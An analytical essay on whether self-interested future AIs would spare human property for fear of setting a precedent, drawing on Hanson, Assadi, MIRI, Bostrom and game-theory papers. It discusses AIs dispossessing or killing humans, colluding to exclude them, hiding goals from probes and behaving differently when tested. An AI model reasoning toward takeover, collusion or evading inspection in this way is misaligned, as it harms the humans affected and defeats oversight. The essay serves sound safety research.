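A tenant who hears that a court let a landlord evict a family without notice learns that landlords can now do this, even though she learns nothing about her own landlord's character. The precedent argument applies the same reasoning to AIs. If AIs dispossess humans, an AI that sees it happen learns that the strong may now take everything from anyone too weak to stop them, even if it learns very little about what those AIs are like. An AI that expects to be weak one day has a reason to dislike that rule, and so a reason not to help establish it.

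Selective agents weaken this argument much less than they weaken the waiter rule. An AI could be certain that its partners are honest with equals and ruthless toward the weak, and still fear them, because it may not always be their equal.

### From short people to Alaskans

The economist Robin Hanson set out the background to the argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*. His students wanted future robots to be weak, and experts at a workshop wanted robots with the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing the point. He compared humans, once robots outdo them at everything, to retirees in a foreign country, who need the people there to respect their savings but not to share their values. He argued that humans could live well if the robots use "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans.

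That post doesn't explain why robots would go on applying their law to humans. Commenters kept bringing up extermination, so Hanson answered them the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, quoting an essay he had written in 1994. He wrote that short people could perhaps band together and kill all the tall people tonight, but blond people might be next, and nobody knows where it would end. He argued that organising a majority against a small group is hard, but doing it once makes it easier to do again, so everyone who joins the first attack should be more afraid of a second. He concluded that if robots gain power gradually and stay well integrated into society, they would have no more reason to exterminate humans than people have to exterminate retirees.

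Retirees are a favorable example, since people love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a reply to Hanson that partly agrees with him, notes that such examples can't separate the effects of law and empathy. A better test would be people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. The reply suggests, only as an impression, that even they usually do much better than they would without law.

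Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI developers, has since based a policy proposal on the same fear. *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026) proposes letting AIs earn wages and own things, so that they have a stake in property rights. In a similar proposal by Salib and Goldstein (2026), peace depends on AIs wanting to keep trading with humans. But Assadi's argument is meant to work even if nobody wants to hire humans anymore and people live entirely on income from land and shares.

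Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property that doesn't belong to the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it all, and they would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but he thinks the bigger reason is that everyone would wonder who was next, and people who expect to be robbed stop working and investing. Divided equally, the seized property would come to about $3,000 per person, which isn't much in return for making your own property less secure.

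Assadi also mentions the Bolsheviks, who seized most of Russia's land and factories after 1917. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output then fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures weren't the only cause. They also threatened almost everyone who owned anything. An economy can collapse when nobody's property is safe, but AIs would be considering robbing only one group, which everyone can easily tell apart from the rest.

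The pastor Martin Niemöller is a better example of the fear coming true. As Assadi tells it, Niemöller at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He had assumed that the mistreatment would not extend to Christians, and he became a dissident when the regime went after Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

In the interview, Assadi imagines a future with several ranks of AI. Humans are the weakest group, followed by the A, B and C AIs. If humans lose everything, the A AIs will notice that they are now at the bottom. The B and C AIs are safer for now, but better models will eventually make them obsolete too, and they will then live on their savings, as the humans did.

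### What the fear is worth

Suppose an AI's share of what humans own would be worth 2 to it, and its own holdings are worth 100. There is a 50 percent chance that it will later become obsolete, in which case stronger AIs could take everything it has. Dispossessing humans raises the risk that they would do so by 10 percentage points, for example from 20 to 30 percent. The AI counts a future loss at 0.8 of a present one. Its expected loss is therefore

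0.8 × 0.5 × 0.10 × 100 = 4.

That is more than the gain of 2, so the AI leaves humans alone. If dispossessing them raises the risk by only 2 points, the expected loss is 0.8 and the AI takes their property. It breaks even if the risk rises by 5 points.

| Case | Gain | AI's holdings | Chance of obsolescence | Rise in risk | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong precedent | 2 | 100 | 50% | 10 points | 4 | Refrains |
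| Weak precedent | 2 | 100 | 50% | 2 points | 0.8 | Takes |
| AI that owns nothing | 2 | 0 | 50% | 10 points | 0 | Takes |
| AI that never becomes obsolete | 2 | 100 | 0% | 10 points | 0 | Takes |
| Humans who own more | 20 | 100 | 50% | 10 points | 4 | Takes |

The third row is why Assadi wants AIs to have property, since an AI that owns nothing can't be afraid of losing it. The last row is a problem for his proposal. When AIs first start earning wages, they will own very little and humans will own nearly everything, so AIs will have the most to gain from robbing humans and the least to lose. MIRI, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, imagines a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to serve them. We wouldn't expect that arrangement to last, whatever the law said. Assadi expects AIs to earn and invest until they own most things, after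 which their fear of losing their own property would outweigh what they could gain by taking the humans' small share. The dangerous period is before that, although AIs might also be too weak then to win a fight.

Most of the dispute is about the rise in risk. Assadi thinks that robbing humans would make every AI's property noticeably less safe, and MIRI thinks it would hardly matter, so they could agree on every other number in the first two rows and still disagree about what the AI will do. Neither gives a figure for the rise, and it's hard to see how anyone could estimate one today.

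The AI's own decision also has to cause the rise. Suppose a thousand AIs are about to seize everything humans own, and one more is wondering whether to join them. The thousand will set the precedent whether or not it joins, so it gives up 2 by staying out and is no safer. All of the AIs might prefer that nobody rob the humans, and each might still take its share. Fear of the precedent can restrain them only if a single refusal makes a difference, or if AIs punish those that take part.

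Law is supposed to provide the punishment. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes a very large group whose members commit in advance to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority then has to recruit a new majority in secret, and each person they approach might report them. This does not depend on human psychology, so it could work among AIs. But the AIs would have to include humans among those they defend, which raises again the question of why they would.

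Filan raised another worry in the AXRP interview. Robbing humans might be a bad idea for every AI, but each might still have a small chance of doing it, say 0.5 percent. If the chances are independent, 139 AIs are enough to make it more likely than not that at least one will try. Once one has succeeded, the rule is already weaker, so the next AI harms its own prospects less by joining in. Assadi agreed that this chain reaction could happen. He suggested that AIs might police one another to prevent it, as he thinks the United States should have policed settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

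### Where AIs might draw the line

If a group stands out clearly from everyone else, robbing it may not make anyone else feel less safe. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes such a boundary as "a good stopping point on a slippery slope", because people can treat the robbery as a special case. The boundary also makes the robbery easier to organise, since everyone can guess which side others will take. This is a problem for Hanson's argument because the boundary between humans and AIs is sharp, unlike the one between short and tall people.

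MIRI thinks AIs would draw the line between AIs and humans, as the farmer in its example does between people and hens. *On Owning Galaxies*, a forum post, takes the same view. Such a rule would protect every AI that matters, no matter how obsolete it became.

Assadi replies that there are many natural ways to divide up the world and that most never lead to war. He sees no particular reason for AIs to unite against humans instead of forming coalitions with some humans, or with some AIs against others. He thinks the boundary between humans and AIs would matter mainly if humans enslaved AIs, because slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing. In 1804, for instance, the ruler of newly independent Haiti ordered the deaths of the French who remained there. To prevent this, Assadi proposes putting humans and AIs under the same law from the start. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*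 gives similar advice and adds that a wide range of robots and part-human beings would help blur the line between humans and AIs.

I don't think this fully answers MIRI, since AIs would only need to notice that none of them is in the group being mistreated. They wouldn't need to hate humans or feel solidarity with one another. The best support for Assadi is probably that AIs also differ from one another, and some of today's models already treat other AIs differently because of something as minor as a name. An AI that knew this might doubt that its peers would mistreat only humans.

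Filan proposed a different line in the interview. AIs could let anyone who does useful work keep their property and take it from everyone else. The A AIs would then be safe even though they are weaker than the others. Assadi answered that the A AIs will stop being useful one day, and that a rule against feeding those who don't work is bad for anyone who plans to retire. This seems right to me, because a useful AI can become useless and so has reason to fear Filan's line. The same reply doesn't work against MIRI's line, because an AI can't become human.

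AIs might also draw the line at some ability to cooperate that humans lack. People don't make deals with ants. Assadi, following the researcher Katja Grace, thinks this is because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, we might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans can understand offers, and two parties can respect each other's property even when one is much more sophisticated. Amazon, for example, doesn't take ice cream from a man selling it on a beach, even though he has no idea how Amazon runs its business.

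Filan objected that a pig in some sense understands not wanting to be killed, and people kill pigs anyway. Assadi said that animals don't observe a rule against killing either. Filan pointed out that the argument had never required the victims to follow the rule themselves. AIs were supposed to spare humans out of fear of stronger AIs, so by the same logic humans should spare pigs out of fear of AIs. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about this, whereas future AIs will be unable to avoid thinking about it.

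Filan's impression is that people who work on the risks of AI are more often vegetarian than the general public, but that most still eat meat. Assadi said he would consider becoming a vegetarian again. This is a very informal test, and these people may simply doubt that AIs will care what they ate. Still, it is one of the few ways to check whether expecting to be overtaken by AI makes people kinder to the weak, and the effect seems small.

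A rule against theft may not protect humans even if AIs follow it. According to *On Owning Galaxies*, an advanced AI could surely find a legally binding way to get people to sign away their property. That would also set a precedent, but an AI that trusts itself to read a contract has little reason to fear the same treatment.

### AIs that expect to stay on top

The argument also assumes that AIs fall behind, and they might not if they can keep getting upgrades. Assadi raised this possibility himself, and asked why humans couldn't be upgraded as well, perhaps after someone had copied their brains into computers. Filan thought this would be harder, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to improve, whereas brains didn't evolve to be easy to improve. Progress might also stop once AIs are as good as physics allows. Assadi answered that the economy could still change. When he was 12, children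 collected rubber bracelets in the shape of animals, and an AI that was the best in the world at making those would have been in trouble when the fad passed.

An AI that was certain of staying on top would have no direct reason to fear the precedent, as the fourth row of the table shows, but the AIs that work for it might. Filan and Assadi discussed a world in which the strongest AIs do 60 percent of the work and weaker ones do the rest. If the strongest dispossess humans, the weaker ones may conclude that they are next and go on strike, or at least demand higher pay. With the numbers used above, their response would outweigh the gain if it reduced the value of a top AI's holdings by more than 2.5 percent, since 0.8 × 2.5 is 2.

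Filan objected that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the same computers. Human conquerors can't fill land with copies of themselves, so AIs might find conquest more tempting than people do. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first. He also thought that simple, repetitive jobs will always suit small, cheap models, so the strongest AIs would just have to build more small models to replace the ones they destroyed.

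These replies are reasonable, but they assume the weaker AIs are afraid. If those AIs also see the treatment of humans as a special case, they have no reason to strike. So the possibility of a strike doesn't answer MIRI's objection, because it depends on the same disputed number.

If one AI dominates everything, there is no one left to strike or to learn from the precedent. Assadi concedes that property rights would then be useless. He gives a 5 to 10 percent chance to the usual route to this outcome, in which AI research speeds itself up explosively. His estimate depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has exceeded 1 in recent AI research, but that it would be lower in an explosion, because there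 would be no time to build new chips.

He also expected a long period of working side by side, because the models of early 2026 could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. That argument weakens as models' abilities become more even. MIRI thinks a single dominant AI is hard to rule out, and adds that several AIs could merge or jointly build one successor to act for them all. If AIs can inspect one another's minds, they may not need to guess from past conduct whether they are safe.

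Assadi told AXRP that he would put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent even if AIs had property rights. He thought it might be twice as high if they didn't.

### Broken treaties

The United States broke its treaties with Native American tribes once it was strong enough. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, though people sometimes cite it as a case in which robbing the weak made sense for the strong. Thomas Jefferson wanted the tribes to take up modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up most of the rest in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". The Cherokees adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one. Andrew Jackson abandoned Jefferson's policy, and the government drove the Cherokees and other tribes west to what is now Oklahoma. According to Assadi, tribes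 further west then had good reason not to trust American offers, and the wars against them became more costly.

Assadi says he isn't an expert on this history, and the loss of trust is hard to measure. Tribes kept signing treaties with the United States until Congress ended the practice in 1871, but they often had little choice, so their signatures don't prove that they trusted it.

In any case, this is a different consequence from the one the precedent argument depends on. The western tribes could see that they might be next, but the precedent could have restrained the United States only if it had feared that a stronger country would one day do the same to it. There isn't much sign that it feared this, and it kept getting stronger.

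The better comparison with AI peers is the countries of Europe, which were at least as powerful as the United States at the time. They don't seem to have held the removals against it. After the army marched the Cherokees west in 1838, Britain still settled disputed borders with the United States by treaty in 1842 and 1846. Americans did lose Europe's trust in those years, but that was because several American states stopped paying interest on their bonds, many of which Europeans owned. In 1842 the federal government found that it couldn't borrow in Europe either, although it hadn't defaulted itself. A banker in London could easily imagine being the next victim of a default, but not of a removal. MIRI would predict roughly the same of AIs, that they wouldn't hold the mistreatment of humans against another AI because they wouldn't expect to be treated that way themselves.

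Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything benefited those who did it. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and by the time Europeans arrived around 1800, its people had much simpler technology than the colonists. The colonists killed many of them in small fights and moved the survivors to a smaller island, where most died. Assadi thinks humans are in a better position because the gap between humans and AIs will start small and both can begin under the same law. He also says the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with.

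That last point is doubtful. In 1846 a group of the exiles on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor and had kept their side of it. If they were right, the colony broke a deal, and it is hard to find anyone who trusted the colony less as a result.

In Assadi's other examples, conquerors left people some of their property. The British let many Indian princes keep their lands, and members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. In one story he tells, the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser pointed out that it would be better to tax them. But these conquerors got something in return, such as taxes or help governing. Humans who no longer produced anything would have nothing similar to offer.

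AIs could also do serious harm by taking only part of what humans own. Jefferson's plan, which Assadi thinks was economically rational though not necessarily just, would have taken most of the tribes' land. When Filan asked whether we should expect AIs to take, say, a tenth of what humans own, Assadi said this was a lot more likely if AIs had no property of their own.

### Stronger observers that nobody has seen

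An AI that dominates the Earth could still be wrong to think that nothing is more powerful. The idea that the strong should behave as if someone stronger might be watching is old. *Silver Rule* quotes Seneca's advice to Roman slaveholders: "Treat your inferior as you would wish your superior to treat you." The mathematician I. J. Good, an early writer on superintelligent machines, is usually credited with a very similar rule.

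As moral advice, the rule is clear enough. It gives a selfish AI a reason to spare humans only if the way its superiors treat it somehow depends on how it treats humans. Letters and essays that try to persuade such an AI make different assumptions about who those superiors are:

| Unseen observer | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The AI's own successors | They learn how it treated its creators, and copy it |
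| Aliens | They exist, they find out what happened to humans, and they care |
| Simulators | The AI's world is a simulation, and whoever runs it rewards kindness to the humans inside |
| Bostrom's "cosmic host" | The most powerful beings in existence share norms, and those norms protect humans |

Chakrabarti's letter to future AIs appeals to the first three. An AI that spreads through space will have to create agents too far away to control, since no signal travels faster than light, and their goals may drift from its own. It would then benefit from a norm against eliminating one's creators. This is probably the best of these precedents, because the AI, like the humans, would have created something stronger than itself. But the AI could also protect itself in other ways, such as building its successors more carefully than humans built it, and successors that didn't care about humans might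 not treat the humans' fate as a precedent.

The aliens in the letter may have picked up human radio signals, and might be able to distinguish people who survived from people the AI had killed and later recreated. Chakrabarti concedes that nobody knows what the aliens would want, and argues that an AI should therefore be careful about anything drastic. The simulators may be testing whether the AI can be trusted. That is closer to the waiter rule than to a precedent, because they would be judging the AI's character.

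Chakrabarti also mentions a possibility that doesn't require anyone to be watching. If powerful agents in similar situations tend to reason alike, an AI's choice is evidence about what the others choose. An AI that decides to crush the weak should therefore expect a stronger agent, reasoning the same way, to crush it. The argument works only if the stronger agent's reasoning resembles the AI's, which the AI would have trouble checking.

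The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most general version of the argument in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning whatever beings have the most influence over everything that exists. They could be distant civilisations, simulators, gods or superintelligences that humans have yet to build. They may have norms, and a superintelligence would have prudential reasons to follow them and would be better than humans at working out what they are.

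But Bostrom doesn't argue that these norms would protect humans. He mentions that more powerful civilisations might have more influence over them. He also considers a host made up mostly of AIs that escaped their creators' control. If such AIs usually end up with the same goal, these observers might prefer that humans lose control of AI too. *What can we say about the cosmic host?* (2026) breaks Bostrom's argument into a ladder of separate claims, which is useful because an AI could accept that the host exists but reject the claim that it cares about humans.

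Bostrom's earlier manuscript, *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), suggests how such a host might matter. It describes people as building an inner model that warns them when they are about to do something that would make somebody angry at them if it came out. Humans' anger couldn't hurt an AI with a model like this, so the model would give it no useful warning about them unless it thought someone stronger might be angry on their behalf.

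The earlier calculation applies here, except that the 50 percent chance of obsolescence drops out because the observers are already stronger than the AI. If they could take all of its holdings, the AI should spare humans when not sparing them would raise the risk of this by more than 2.5 percentage points, since 0.8 × 0.025 × 100 is 2. For an AI that expects to own whole galaxies, the Earth would be worth far less than 2 percent of its holdings. If it were worth 0.01 on the same scale, a rise of about one hundredth of a percentage point would be enough.

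The AI also has to consider observers who would punish it for *sparing* humans, perhaps because they dislike waste or want the Earth for something else. In the AXRP interview, Assadi objected that he could invent a being with any preferences he liked and would then have to bargain with it. Filan replied that some beings are more likely than others because most would have had to evolve, so we can infer something about what they want. If Filan is right, the risks of punishment for harming and for sparing humans needn't cancel out. But for the argument to work, the AI would still have to believe that kind observers outnumber hostile ones, or are at least more powerful, and it would have almost no evidence about either.

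An AI may also gain much more from getting rid of humans than the value of their land. Filan thinks an early AI would want to kill people mainly because they might interfere with it or build a rival AI with different goals. An AI worried about a rival would be weighing a visible danger against hypothetical observers.

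## What changes if AIs can inspect one another directly

A signal is useful only while the thing it signals is hidden. In the first signalling example, 40 of 100 agents were trustworthy, and an observer gained an average of 1 per agent it met by accepting only those that were kind to humans. If the observer could tell from each agent's code whether it was trustworthy, it would accept exactly those 40, gain an average of 2, and learn nothing more from how the agents had treated humans.

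### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied the extreme case, where each player is a computer program that reads the other's source code before it moves. They usually test this on the prisoner's dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two players who cooperate get 2 each and two who defect get 0. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. As in the earlier version, a player always earns more by defecting, so self-interested players both defect.

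Moshe Tennenholtz described a solution in 2004. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. The two copies cooperate, and a player that switches to a defecting program gets 0 instead of 2. Neither player can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. But this equilibrium is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, the programs will defect if someone adds even a comment to one of them.

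*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents a sturdier program called FairBot. It cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, so as long as its proofs are sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate.

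They do cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let A be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. If there were a proof of A, each FairBot would find it and cooperate. So if A is provable, A is true.
2. Step 1 follows from the text of the two programs, so it is itself provable.
3. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if A is provable, then A is true", it can also prove A.
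4. A proof of A therefore exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

This works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages. A real program can't search for proofs forever, but the result still holds if the search limit is high enough, and Duclaux and colleagues have a computer-checked proof of this. But small changes to the rule matter a great deal. In their results, a program that cooperates *unless* it can prove the other will defect ends up defecting against its own copy.

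### Why a party that can't read code gains nothing

An AI that defects against FairBot does worse than if it had cooperated, because FairBot predicts the defection from the AI's code and defects too. A human who can't read the AI's code will act the same way whatever program the AI runs. Defecting therefore gets the AI 3 instead of 2 if the human cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the human defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that, in equilibrium, a player that can always change what it does without the other noticing will do whatever benefits it most given the other's move.

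People could try to be so reliably cooperative that an AI could prove it. FairBot would cooperate with them, but Barasz and colleagues consider this a weakness and prefer PrudentBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It therefore defects against anyone who cooperates unconditionally.

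They defend this with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, so it is technically cooperating. Nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends. They add that a person might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behavior. An AI could think of humans much as we think of the virus, because humans can't predict what the AI will do either.

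AIs that read one another could also agree to protect the unconditionally generous. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, studied a game in which one player either splits an endowment equally or takes all of it, and the recipient has no say. Each player's strategy is a short public text, and a language model works out what it implies for each recipient. Chivalry, one of the nine strategies, treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares. Another, Cooperation coalition, takes from players who always share, because their generosity lets exploiters keep profiting.

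Chivalry is a version of the waiter rule for players who can read each other's intentions. In Glass's payoffs, a player gains about 0.68 by taking from an unconditional sharer but loses about 3.43 if a chivalrous player refuses to share with it. Exploitation therefore benefits a player only if there are more than about five unconditional sharers for each chivalrous player. When Glass simulated populations from 2,000 random starting points under strong selection, about 20 percent ended up protecting the unconditional sharers and about 80 percent drove them almost to extinction.

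So transparency alone doesn't determine how the weak are treated. Chivalry won mostly where it was already common, and how common it is among AIs might depend on how people had trained them. Humans would also be harder to protect than Glass's unconditional sharers, because those sharers take turns dividing the money and so give as well as receive.

### An agent that two AIs build together

Real AIs may not be able to prove much about each other. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, MIRI says it uses proof as a stand-in for more general reasoning and doesn't expect AIs to run on proofs. It also suggests a more practical arrangement: two superintelligences could supervise the construction of a third that both trust. They would give it power little by little until it could carry out their deal by itself. MIRI compares this to two rulers sealing an alliance by marrying and having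 a child, except that the superintelligences would understand the AI they built in detail.

Neither AI would then need to know much about the other's character, because the third AI would enforce the deal. The third AI would protect humans only if at least one of its builders wanted it to. MIRI thinks humans could neither propose a trustworthy design nor recognise one that would cheat them, so they couldn't safely join such a project.

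Assadi, who argues that AIs would respect human property for fear of losing their own, doubts that inspection will work so well. He says that neural networks are "opaque even to themselves" and are more like brains than formally verifiable software. Seeing another AI's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, might be no more useful than scanning a person's brain. One builder of a joint AI could also hide a back door that a less sophisticated builder might be unable to find. Assadi thinks the reasons for respecting property remain if AIs still have to predict one another from past behaviour.

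The back door objection is a good one when the builders are unequal in ability. An AI far behind its partner, much like humans, would have to rely on the partner's record. Two AIs of similar ability could check each other's work, and they also most resemble the peers in the waiter rule.

### How well today's AIs and researchers can look inside

Language models are already fairly good at reading programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models read 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, *o4-mini*, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with gibberish. The models were in effect predicting how a program would treat someone who never retaliates, which an observer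 using the waiter rule tries to infer from conduct.

The researchers also had agents running on *Kimi-K2* write programs to play against one another over ten rounds of rewriting. Each agent could see its opponent's previous program. At first the programs often analysed the opponent's code during play, but this dropped sharply after the first round, and the agents instead adapted to how the opponent had been playing. So a record of conduct was still useful when agents could read each other's code. Agents told to use deception wrote programs designed to mislead whoever read them.

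Those programs were short pieces of Python, which are much easier to read than neural networks. But an opaque AI could use a short, readable program to handle a particular deal. Its partner would then have to check only that program, provided it could be sure that this was the program running. Barasz and colleagues call perfectly reliable exchange of code one of the most artificial features of their setup.

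For neural networks, the nearest equivalent to reading code is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), probes used to detect deceptive answers were less than 70 percent accurate on models with under 3 billion parameters and about 80 to 90 percent accurate on models with 7 to 14 billion. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes an earlier kind of probe that often misclassified fiction and role-play as deception.

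Probes have improved quickly. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on eight models that had separately been trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from honest denials of goals the model didn't have. Given one of each, they would rank the false denial as more suspicious 90 to 99.7 percent of the time for five of the models, and 63 percent of the time for the model on which they did worst. An earlier study had found probes ineffective on most of the same models. Assadi's claim about opacity therefore looks weaker than it did when he last edited it in January 2026.

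One of the eight models had a goal that depended on whom it was talking to. If its instructions described the user as a business customer, it steered questions about computer chips toward a fictional company called Bird Labs, but it behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2 percent of its denials to free users. The probe also wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest denials, so its result with free users was no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its role with free users, might in a sense believe that it has no such goal.

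The best reason to think that conduct toward humans would still matter is probably that inspection could miss how an AI treats weaker parties. An AI might be honest with its equals and cheat anyone weaker, and a partner that probes it while the two are equals might find no sign of this. Humans may already be weaker than the AI, so how it treats them could show how it would treat a weaker partner. The partner could instead test a copy of the AI in an imaginary situation where the partner is weak, but the copy might recognise the test. Duclaux and colleagues note that an agent can behave well on every test and differently everywhere else.

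Probes also detect statements that a model believes to be false, which is different from predicting what it will do later. An AI that sincerely intends to keep a deal would pass this test, even if it would change its mind once it became more powerful. An AI might also refuse to be examined, since this could reveal its capabilities to a rival.

### When inspection only partly works

Cooperation may not require much transparency. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs that received only partial information about their opponents. They measured transparency by how much this information reduced a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity, as a percentage. When programs had to be at least 80 percent confident before cooperating, full cooperation was impossible at 47 percent transparency, but every simulated population reached it at 48 percent. Programs that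 needed only 50 percent confidence could fully cooperate at 14 percent transparency, while those that needed certainty required full transparency.

Language models also respond to rough information about a partner. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, most of the nine models always defected in a prisoner's dilemma when told that the other player was 0 percent similar to them, and always cooperated when told that it was 100 percent similar. A human would presumably score low on similarity, so AIs that relied on it could cooperate with one another and leave humans out.

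Partial inspection can also remove much of the doubt that makes mistreatment of humans look dangerous. In an earlier example, an observer with 5 to gain and 100 to lose avoided an agent that mistreated humans, because it saw a 50 percent chance that the agent would mistreat anyone weak enough. Suppose a fallible inspection lowers that estimate to 10 percent. The risk of betrayal then falls from 10 percent to 2, and the observer would expect to gain 2.9. Any estimate below about 24 percent would make the partnership worthwhile.

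The agent in that example is selective, and the inspection has shown the observer that its cruelty probably stops at humans. Once selective agents know that observers can see this, they have less reason to be kind. Suppose that, of 100 agents:

- 30 are trustworthy toward everyone and always treat humans well.
- 30 are selective.
- 40 are exploitative.

Suppose also that 90 percent of the selective and exploitative agents will treat humans well if it wins them partners, and that an observer accepts an agent only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be trustworthy toward peers. Without inspection, 93 agents treat humans well, and observers accept them because 57 of the 93 are trustworthy toward peers. Observers shun the other 7 because only 3 of those are trustworthy toward peers.

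If inspection correctly clears a third of the agents that are trustworthy toward peers and reveals nothing about the rest, observers will accept the cleared agents however they treat humans. The 9 selective agents among them that were kind to humans for the sake of their reputation can then stop being kind and still be accepted.

| Trustworthy agents that inspection clears | Agents that treat humans well | Kind agents without clearance that are trustworthy toward peers |
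|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 61% |
| A third | 84 | 51% |
| All | 30 | None |

In the middle row, 80 of the 100 agents have no clearance, so observers still need to know how those agents treat humans. Even so, humans are worse off than before. The agents without clearance are also less trustworthy as a group, because inspection removed only good partners. If inspection cleared more than about 37 percent of the trustworthy agents, most of the remaining kind agents would be exploitative. Observers would then have to turn at least some of them away, which would make kindness to humans less rewarding for every agent without clearance.

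If inspection exposed exploitative agents, they would lose one reason to be kind to humans, since kindness could no longer win them partners. Inspection might still help humans if it made being exploitative less advantageous for AIs. MIRI expects that AIs may redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. A rule against exploiting anyone might be easier to verify than one that made an exception allowing the exploitation of humans, especially if partners worried about what else the exception allowed. But an AI that adopted the general rule would give up whatever it could have gained by exploiting humans, so it would come out ahead only if being easier to verify gained it more.
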